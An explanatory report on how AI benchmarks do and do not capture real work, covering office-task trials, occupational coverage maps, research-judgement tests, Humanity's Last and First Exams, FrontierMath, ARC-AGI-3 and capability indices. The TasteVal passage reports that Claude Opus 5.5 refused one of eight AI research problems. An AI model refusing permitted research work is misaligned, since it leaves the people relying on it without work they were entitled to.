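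The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that calls for taste. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's charts but put too much information in its graph, while the group's designer made a simple one. According to Hong and colleagues, every deliverable would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. Employees' first drafts often need revision too, so an average for the staff under the same rules would make the 65% easier to interpret.

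In November 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer systems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

The selection of tasks makes that result look a little worse for AI than it is. Before publishing in October, the researchers removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If researchers keep removing tasks once AI can do them, no model will ever pass the remaining ones, however much of the staff's work has moved to AI. To track automation over time, Epoch AI would have to keep counting such tasks. Eleven tasks from one research group are also too few to draw many conclusions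 about other offices. Within that group, though, the evidence is unusually direct, since the same people set the standard and decide what to hand over to AI.

In October 2026, Epoch AI also compared AI with the best recent work of human researchers by testing whether models could invent a new method for training AI. One model achieved 15% of the improvement that a human-devised method had brought, and another achieved 2%. This is a much harder standard than an ordinary employee's work, because the human method had succeeded and, as contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR, most research ideas fail. A typical researcher with the same time and budget might also have achieved only a small part of the gain. The test is good evidence that these models could not yet match successful human research on demand, but it doesn't show how they compare with researchers whose attempts fail.

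## What benchmark tasks leave out of real jobs

Epoch AI tested models on the work of one office. GDPval samples 44 occupations, and the Remote Labor Index samples 23 categories of freelance work. In October 2026, Mercor, the company behind the accounting study, tried to estimate how much of the US economy such tests cover together. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to O*NET, the government database OpenAI had used to choose GDPval's occupations. O*NET lists 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks that people in them do. The 22 tasks it lists for lawyers include drafting wills and leases, and supervising legal assistants.

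Mercor looked for benchmarks that make a model do the work instead of answering questions about it, that resemble what businesses commonly need, and that the best models have not saturated. A language model then tagged each test item with every O*NET task the item seemed to involve. A task counts as covered if at least five items have its tag, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is.

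By this rule, the 29 benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or 5% of the total, in 208 occupations. Americans spend about 10% of their working hours on those tasks. The benchmarks also leave out most tasks within the 208 occupations. They cover an average of fewer than five tasks in each, while O*NET lists about 20 for the average occupation.

Coverage varies widely by occupational group. It includes 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners and 9 of the 62 in education and libraries. Twelve groups of mostly professional and office jobs contain 193 of the 208 covered occupations. The other ten groups, which include construction, farming and food service, contain the remaining 15, and six of those groups have none.

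Benchmarks also favour tasks that AI could plausibly speed up, in occupations with a large total wage bill (the average wage multiplied by the number of workers). A modestly paid occupation can therefore have a large wage bill if it employs enough people. Benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but rarely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, though these tasks are similarly exposed to AI. Mercor concludes that smaller, middle-income office jobs get too little attention.

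### How far the result depends on the rule

GDPval shows how demanding the five-item rule is. Its public set has five items per occupation, so on its own it would cover a task only if all five involved that task or if items written for other occupations happened to match. Requiring only one item would probably make coverage much higher, but even five items are very few for measuring ability. If a model succeeds on four out of five, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. A looser rule would count more tasks as covered without giving an employer much information about them.

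Measured coverage also depends on whether one counts job families, occupations or tasks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) maps 43 benchmarks onto O*NET and counts a work domain as covered if a single benchmark item matches it. It reports that the benchmarks cover 56.5% of work domains, which is consistent with 13 of O*NET's 23 job families. Mercor used a stricter rule and fewer benchmarks, yet found at least one covered occupation in 16 of 22 families, or 73%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies chose different benchmarks. But within Mercor's data alone, coverage falls from 73% of job families to 23% of occupations and 5% of tasks.

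Mercor calls its results provisional and lists several reasons why coverage may be higher than it found. It left out many benchmarks, limited the number per job family, and excluded saturated tests, which may cover work that AI already does well. The O*NET task list is also incomplete. Stanford researchers interviewed workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks missing from it, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database*. Adding such tasks would lower the coverage percentage unless benchmarks already tested them.

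Mercor has a commercial interest in finding large gaps, but Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford also found a strong imbalance. Test items are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. By their estimate, 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the items concern it. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. They attribute this mostly to benchmark designers preferring work with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to check.

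It could take some 89,000 new test items to cover every work task that benchmarks leave out, at five items per task. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shortcut. Prunty and colleagues rated AI systems on 18 abilities, such as working memory, using the ADeLe method of Zhou and colleagues, and asked 410 employees in six fields how much each ability matters in their work. Combining the two sets of ratings gives a suitability score for work that no benchmark tests. However, the employees rated how important each ability is, not what level of it their work requires. A system could therefore score high for a task and still lack the memory to do it. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide where to run a pilot, which would still have to test whether the system can do the work.

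### Missing context and open goals

A test can match an O*NET task and still leave out much of what makes the task hard on the job, as METR's list of differences and its results on messier tasks suggest. Tests leave out context partly because researchers want a human baseline. METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both the AI and the contractors. Researchers can't give a contractor two years' experience at a company, so they put all the necessary information in the instructions and files. The test therefore can't measure the advantage of an employee who already knows the company.

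Benchmark tasks also usually state what to produce, so they leave out the part of a professional's job that involves noticing what the client should have asked. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) is designed to test this in tax work, with 50 simulated cases containing 1,789 files, some of which conflict. In one case, a client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether she should sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax exemption on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't warn her that she would lose the exemption if she sold after about the end of August 2027, because she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. If the sale fell through and took another eight months, she could miss that deadline.

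OpenAI, describing its own product, reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at work with open goals. It says the model fills in routine gaps from context, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before making important decisions. In *AppSci-Bench*, the best model drew out most of the requirements by questioning a simulated customer, though fewer than people with AI help did. Benchmarks can therefore test open goals, and current models have some ability to handle them.

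### Other people and limited resources

Dealing with other people is harder to put into a test. Wang and colleagues sort work into 41 skills, and the benchmarks they examined cover 85% of them at least once. But the items concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Few items involve interacting with others, which nearly every job requires. In the records of agents at work that the researchers examined, agents did best on self-contained activities and struggled to coordinate with others, even on simpler tasks.

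Some benchmarks include conversation, usually with a language model playing the other person. A simulated customer answers immediately and has no reason to hide a mistake or protect a budget. The Remote Labor Index includes no client contact, so it leaves out negotiation over what the client will accept.

Limited resources are easier to simulate, and AI already does well with them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts the same AI research problems and the same computing budget, 40 hours on one high-end processor. Each decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming skill made little difference. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each of the eight problems, and the best attempt was the baseline.

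They then compared how much computing each side needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need about 17 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. Each of its attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed the result.

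Processor time is an unusually simple resource because a test can count it exactly and requests for more don't bother anyone. An office can also run short of colleagues' attention or a client's patience. The processor-time budget left out the computing the models used for their own reasoning, although they had to finish within 120 hours.

### Costly mistakes and responsibility

Most benchmarks average over tasks, so a disastrous error counts the same as a harmless one. Losing the exemption could cost Anna $37,500 if she had $250,000 of gains taxed at 15%. Suppose an agent saves $300 of an adviser's time per client, but one client in a hundred loses $37,500 because the agent left out a warning. The average loss is $375 per client, more than the saving, even though 99% of the agent's answers did no harm. Whether the agent is a bad choice also depends on how often human advisers forget the same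 warning, which Surge AI would need a human baseline to measure.

Prunty and colleagues argue that predictable failures matter more to an employer than a high average score. If a system fails only on handwritten receipts, a firm can give those to a person. If another system fails on 1% of receipts for no apparent reason, someone has to check them all. The first system could therefore be more useful even if it is less accurate. Neither an overall score nor a time horizon can show whether a system's failures are predictable.

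Benchmark tasks also leave out responsibility for the outcome, which a system cannot gain by passing a test. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) estimates how many of 4,577 O*NET tasks are hard to hand over completely because they involve things like dealing with people, legal liability or certification. A keyword search flagged 13.8% of the tasks, while a broader search by meaning flagged 25.0%, so the share depends heavily on the method.

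For each task that involves personal contact, the study then makes a 25% cut to its estimate of how much AI could take over. In one occupation, one of the 15 tasks was flagged, so the occupation's average falls only to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no reduction. This probably understates how much responsibility matters. If the flagged task is certifying a company's accounts, an AI could do all 15 tasks perfectly in a benchmark without changing who is liable. The company would still need a licensed person to sign, and that person would want to check the other 14 tasks first.

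### Passing the tests and passing a review

Automatic scoring leaves out whatever the scoring program doesn't check. In 2025 METR found that code which passed automatic tests often failed when people reviewed the whole piece of work. A test can show that a function returns the right values, but the people who maintain the software also need to understand the function, fit it in with the rest of the code and change it later.

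Using an AI reviewer doesn't yet solve this. The AI judge on the Remote Labor Index graded too generously and had trouble with the same professional software as the AI workers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

Work that fails review can still be useful. One piece of code may need ten minutes of tidying and another a complete rewrite, but a pass rate counts both as failures. A strict review can therefore make work that isn't ready to use look less useful than it is, while automatic tests exaggerate how much of an AI's work is ready.

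### Judging research proposals

For some work, reviewers disagree about what is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, little more than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only preferences the researchers felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and they estimate human agreement on those pairs at 77%.

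The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model scored well below the human estimate but not clearly above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Baig and colleagues calculated the 77% human figure by taking a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers who hadn't supplied the label, then checking whether the same proposal came out ahead. The two scores in a comparison could therefore come from different people, one of whom might be a more generous marker. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, so the models may be further behind than the 77% suggests.

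Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it, which may explain the difference. That would be a specific fault, perhaps one developers can correct, rather than a general inability to judge research.

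A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had made a serious effort. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used little text for reasoning and couldn't search the web. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which succeeded.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals in four fields with human papers from 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature up to 2025. They took up many of the same problems and general methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. The proposals least like any human paper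 did worst, so the models weren't simply proposing good ideas that people had missed.

This comparison favours people, because researchers tend to publish the projects that worked. A fairer baseline would include the ideas they tried and abandoned.

### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make such findings part of a broader argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), which describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Lee had expected something similar in April, because researchers struggle to judge even people's performance on long, loosely defined projects. If the gap is growing, benchmarks will increasingly exaggerate AI's progress at work, since most test what is easy to verify.

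The results on research judgement are evidence of a gap. Opus 5.5 beat the best experts in *TasteVal*, where an experiment produces a score within hours, while the models in *TASTE* barely beat chance at choosing proposals whose value might not be clear for years. Showing that the gap is growing would also require knowing how results have changed over time.

| Test | What decides whether the work is good | How results have changed |
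|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | A program, within hours | Efficiency has doubled every 3 months since December 2025 |
| GDPval | Professionals comparing finished work | Win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o and 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Remote Labor Index | People judging as a client would | From 2.5% to about 16% in about eight months, partly with better software |
| METR's evaluation designs | METR's own researchers | From "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" in about a year |
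| *TASTE* | Agreement with expert preferences | No clear rise above chance |

AI has improved quickly on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index even though no program can reliably grade their tasks, which is a problem for the simplest form of the argument. People can judge a finished spreadsheet or animation within an hour or two, and they usually agree more than they did about the research proposals. AI seems to lag most where experts can't tell soon afterwards whether a decision was right. Such open-ended work is only part of what programs can't grade, but it includes some of a company's most important decisions.

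The trend in *TasteVal* is also less dramatic than the table suggests. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency at finding good results doubled only every 14 months before December 2025, though it has risen much faster since. The quality of the final result relative to the experts', regardless of how much computing it took, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

*TASTE* is too small to show whether AI models are getting better at long-term research judgement. An improvement from 50% to 58% would be valuable to a research laboratory, but it would be within the margin of error on 92 pairs. There is good evidence of a wide gap between AI performance on quickly checkable research and on long-term research judgement. The gap is plausibly growing, but showing this would take repeated measurements on a much larger set of decisions, preferably ones whose outcomes are eventually known.

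### What AI does that no worker does

Benchmarks built from human jobs also leave out work that only AI can do. O*NET lists what people are employed to do now, so Mercor's map omits tasks that would be absurd to give to a person, such as answering one question by reading every email a company has ever sent.

METR deliberately doesn't count work as a long task if it can be divided up. One of its examples is searching a text of ten million words for a few facts. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 17 working weeks to read it. The rule makes sense for measuring how well a system keeps track of a complicated project. But a company rarely has hundreds of people free to share the reading, so in practice the search doesn't happen. An AI that makes the search affordable can be valuable even if its time horizon hasn't increased.

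A test that scores only the result also leaves out speed. Claude Opus 5 finished the exercises in Barton's study far faster than the accountants did. A manager who gets accounts that quickly can ask for five versions under different assumptions before making a decision. Scoring the accuracy of one version doesn't measure the value of having the other four.

Benchmarks can also leave out breadth. Prunty and colleagues note that a language model's factual knowledge vastly exceeds that of any individual. But GDPval compares a model with an accountant on accounting and with an audio technician on stage plans, so the model gets no extra credit for being able to do both. A small business that can't afford a specialist in either field may care more about that breadth than about whether the model would beat the specialist.

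The value of these advantages depends on how long the work takes to check. In OpenAI's data, a professional took 109 minutes to review one deliverable. If an AI produced a thousand deliverables overnight, one person would need about 45 working weeks to review them at that rate. When a program can check the work, as it can for many mathematical proofs and some code, the thousand attempts are useful almost immediately.

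## How the choice of yardstick changes the estimate of remaining headroom

Even for work that benchmarks cover well, a score alone doesn't show how much AI can still improve. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test where the average person scores 60%, experts score 88%, and faulty items cap the score at 96%.

| Reference | Its score | Where the model stands |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | 60% | 30 points ahead |
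| Experts | 88% | 2 points ahead, or about level |
| The ceiling | 96% | 6 points short |

All three descriptions are accurate, but they suit different decisions. A firm choosing between the model and a specialist needs the comparison with experts. A researcher who wants to know whether the test can still rank next year's models needs the ceiling. A population-based scale like the one Romero and colleagues propose would add another reference. Reading the score as a share of 100% overstates the headroom, because four of the ten remaining points are errors in the test. A model that scored 98% would have to reproduce some of those errors, which would suggest it had seen the answer key.

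The headroom also depends on how many times in a row the model has to answer each question correctly. If it has a 90% chance on each try and the tries are independent, its chance of four successes in a row is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In practice, tries are seldom independent. A model that always solved the same 90% of questions and always failed the rest would still score 90% when four successes are required, so most models should score between 66% and 90%.

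People should be scored by the same rule. If tries are independent, the experts would get four in a row right 60% of the time and the average person 13%. The model's 66% is six points above the experts' score under that rule, though it is 22 points below their 88% on a single try.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Test designers can set a model's starting score through their choice of questions. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the designers keep only the 100 it missed, the model starts near zero on the new test, although its ability hasn't changed.

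Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, built a test in much this way. They collected 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 experts, and offered $500,000 in prizes. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Contributors first had to try each question on a panel of leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through to human reviewers.

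The models used in the filter scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. The scores were above zero because a model's answers vary, so it sometimes solved a question it had failed during selection.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At release, early 2025 | GPT-4o / o1 | 2.7% / 8.0% |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research agent | 26.6% |
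| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.3% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3, in a later result | 48.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra / Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | 57.2% / 65.0% |

The February 2025 score comes from Fortune (2025), the two early-2026 scores from the University of Sydney (2026) and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, and the latest from OpenAI. The set-ups differ, so the table is only a rough guide to the pace of progress. Deep research, an agent that gathers information over many steps, scored slightly higher in February 2025 than the 25.3% GPT-5 scored on the leaderboard eleven months later. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was a little early.

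Fortune took the 26.6% to mean that AI might have come over a quarter of the way to the limits of what people know. The exam can't support that reading because its zero point was set by what a few models could do in late 2024. If the organisers had filtered the questions with weaker models, more easy questions would have survived and every later score would have been higher.

The exam is also weak evidence of a gap between models and experts. Its questions had known answers, but the organisers selected them because models couldn't answer them. The "expert" standard also combines the knowledge of about a thousand people, each answering in their own field. No individual could do well on the whole exam, since a specialist in one of its subjects, such as hummingbird anatomy, is unlikely to know another, such as the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew.

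The highest achievable score is uncertain too. Phan and colleagues had other experts check a sample of 200 questions and estimated that these experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. If every disputed answer is wrong, the ceiling is about 85%, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 20 points of headroom instead of 35. The true ceiling may be higher, because a reviewer can be wrong about a specialist's question. On a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was 18% after several reviewers and the question's author had discussed each case, but 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count as a disagreement.

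According to the University of Sydney article, developers optimise their models for this exam, so rising scores show only that the models have got better at its kind of question. Such optimisation probably explains some of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because models have also improved quickly on tests whose questions their developers haven't seen. Phan and colleagues themselves say that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not on its own suggest that a model could do research independently.

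### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), by researchers at Google, uses easy questions to measure how reliable models are. Its 544 prompts, in 136 families of four closely related variants, cover 20 basic abilities, such as counting objects, following a formatting rule and simple arithmetic. In one prompt, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and must count those in front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

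Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and they solved every family of variants when one success in several tries was enough. But when they had to get every variant in a family right on repeated tries, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at its best and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

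If passing a family requires four correct answers to each of four variants, a model must answer correctly 16 times in a row. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would pass only 61% of families. The top five models did much better, so their mistakes must be concentrated in particular families. This helps anyone who can identify the kinds of questions a model gets wrong and avoid using it for them.

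Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The breakdown in Rojas's *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026) is 31% for misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% for miscounting objects. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, so models made errors at least about twice as often on prompts with images as on those without. Letting a model reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. Epoch AI staff found a similar weakness when they laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the manual first shows each piece. The top models scored around 40%, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour.

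Kelly and colleagues also built each family of questions from a seed prompt that at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had answered incorrectly at least once in four tries. The seeds also had to be simple to explain, easy for people, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. Most everyday questions would have been excluded because every model got them right, so the 85.8% does not measure how well models handle everyday questions.

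The selection rules explain much of why models first scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam and above 95% on Humanity's First Exam. A question entered the Last Exam only if nearly every model on the panel got it wrong. A seed for the First Exam needed only one wrong answer in 20 attempts, and the best models tested were newer than the ones that had made the errors. Google is now offering $50,000 in prizes for more everyday questions that current models get wrong. If it builds the next version from them, scores will probably fall even if the models have improved.

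The human standard for this exam is looser than the one for models. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can complete, but people also make mistakes on them, such as miscounting mugs. Someone who answered correctly 98% of the time, with errors occurring at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 72% of the time. To measure how far models fall short of people in reliability, researchers would have to give people the same repeated questions.

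### Near-perfect scores on two hard tests

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has almost no headroom left on two tests designed to be very hard for AI. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a researcher in the field several hours, and sometimes days. Tier 4 is its hardest part. On an older version of Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

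Those scores understate how well the models did, because the test had errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models available then would solve less than 70% of FrontierMath, even with repeated attempts. In June 2026, it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some problems probably seemed beyond the models' reach only because the problem or its answer was wrong.

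The revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. Astra's 97.6% matches 40 of the other 41, and the second-best score in OpenAI's comparison, 87.8%, matches 36. With so few problems, a system that got 40 right could have an underlying success rate anywhere from about 87% to nearly 100%. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems, which is a reason for caution. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI couldn't see and 25% of those it could, so access doesn't seem to have helped that model.

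ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the test's organisers had about 500 members of the public play the games before launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This leaves out anyone who gave up, so it is probably a stricter standard than the typical player would set. Astra beat this baseline on nearly every level and used 52% fewer actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI.

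The headroom here depends on the software around the model. With ARC Prize's standard program, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, Astra scored 62.7% at best. With a second program, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9%. The remaining headroom is therefore 37 points under the standard program but only a tenth of a point under the second. The second program seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard program is better for comparing models from different developers, because it works the same way for all of them. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

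### Why there is no single headroom figure

The same OpenAI announcement reports that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Across these two tests plus FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, its average distance from 100% is 26 points. Researchers often drop saturated tests, and dropping FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 would raise that average to 51 points without any change in the model.

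Results on whole projects are lower still. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 15.8% in mid-2026, and none of Astra's work for Epoch AI was ready to use without revision. A model can score this low on projects and still be nearly perfect on shorter tasks, because errors accumulate. Rojas notes that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time on single questions can still fail most tasks with many steps. At 97% per step, and with no chance to correct a mistake, it would complete a 23-step project half the time. To complete 90% of such projects, it would need about 99.5% per step. The same improvement would therefore be two and a half points on a test of single steps and 40 points on a test of whole projects.

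This arithmetic overstates the remaining headroom on projects when a system notices and repairs its errors, and understates it when one step, such as judging a 3D model by eye, fails nearly every time. The step scores alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

The distances also can't be added up, because they have no common unit. The missing 2.4 points on Tier 4 are one mathematics problem, while each point on the Remote Labor Index is two or three freelance commissions. An estimate of headroom makes sense only when the kind of work, the reference and the rule for success are stated.

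### Measuring models against one another

Once a model beats the best people on a test, comparing the next model with their scores can't show whether it is better than the last. The Epoch AI article on reasoning benchmarks says they usually consist of text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can solve within hours but AI can't. It argues that designers must now give up at least one of these features. If they drop the requirement that experts do better than AI, they need a measure that continues beyond the human range.

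Win rates do this only up to a point. If a model's work beats a professional's in 99% of comparisons, a better model can gain at most one point. Elo ratings avoid the limit by comparing models with one another. Under the usual formula, the chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the rating difference. Suppose model A beats professionals 80% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 241 points. Model B beats model A 80% of the time, so it is another 241 points ahead. Its lead over the professionals is 482 points, which implies that it would beat them 94% of the time. Model C could be as far ahead of B again, at 723 points, and the implied win rate against professionals would rise only to 98%. The ratings keep the three models equally far apart while the win rates against people bunch up near 100%.

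The method works only if someone can tell which of two pieces of work is better. Human judges may fail to see what makes the best work better, and the ratings would then flatten out because the judges had reached their limit. Elo ratings also have no fixed zero, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would change nothing.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a related idea to combine many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the approach to educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams. The predicted score is

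score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that reflects how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

An old model and a new one that never took the same test can still be compared if a middle model took an easy test with the old one and a hard test with the new one. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

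The formula shows that raw scores can mislead. On WinoGrande, it predicts 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, a gap of 10 points. On a harder test, with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26% and 50%, a gap of 24 points. A reader who saw only the WinoGrande scores could think progress had nearly stopped.

Epoch AI scales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Neither anchor is a human score, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the absolute values "meaningless by themselves". In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Because the scale has no top, a score of 166 does not show how much headroom remains. Epoch AI did find at the index's launch that five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, Astra's horizon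 would be about nine times GPT-5's.

A single score also doesn't show differences between fields. Astra scores 170 on a version of the index limited to mathematics and 164 on one limited to software engineering. Fable 5.1 scores 167 on the software engineering version, so which model has less headroom depends on the field.

The index is least reliable for the hardest tests, where users would most like to know how far AI has to go. When every model scores near zero, a very hard test and an impossible one produce almost the same results, so the test's difficulty can't be estimated precisely. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

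The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to add human reference points to the scale by entering groups of people as if they were models. With all the benchmarks included, average people were rated as more capable than experts in a field. Researchers had tested the average people mostly on common-sense questions that are easy for people but had been hard for AI for a long time, and the experts mostly on difficult science. The scale defines difficulty by how AI performs, so the average people got a high rating for answering common-sense questions.

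The group then removed eight of the 38 benchmarks and got the expected order, with average people at 0.55, experts at 2.54 and "top performers" at 4.53. Removing them is reasonable for comparing technical knowledge, but it leaves some of the tests on which people had the clearest advantage out of the human scale. By this measure, AI passed domain experts in 2025. A LessWrong reader objected that this can't be true in any ordinary sense, because experts are still employable. The group replied that it was comparing scores on closed-ended technical questions, not the ability to do an expert's job.

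### Problems nobody has solved

Mathematics allows tests with no human score. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website about problems associated with Paul Erdős, chose 68 statements that nobody had proved or disproved. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a model gets one attempt at each statement, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so no mathematician has to grade the result.

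By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%. The count includes solutions found outside the test, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs, so it isn't any model's score. This is still fast progress, because Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

Bloom kept only problems that people had failed to solve, which reverses the selection rule of Humanity's Last Exam, so the human score starts at zero by design. Concluding from 17 solutions that AI is better than mathematicians would be as misleading as concluding from o1's 8% that it was far worse than experts. Mathematicians have solved many other Erdős problems, which the selection rule excluded.

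The remaining headroom is unknown for a different reason. Nobody knows whether the other 51 statements need a few more hours of computing or ideas that are decades away. As solutions are published, later models may also learn them in training, which would leave Epoch AI with fewer problems for comparing models. Another of its collections uses unsolved problems whose answers a program can test. A mathematician confirms each accepted solution before it counts in the headline result, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

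Optimisation problems are a simpler way to measure performance above the human level. A test can score a model by how much faster it makes a program run. The best human result serves as a reference point, and scores can keep rising after a model passes it.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

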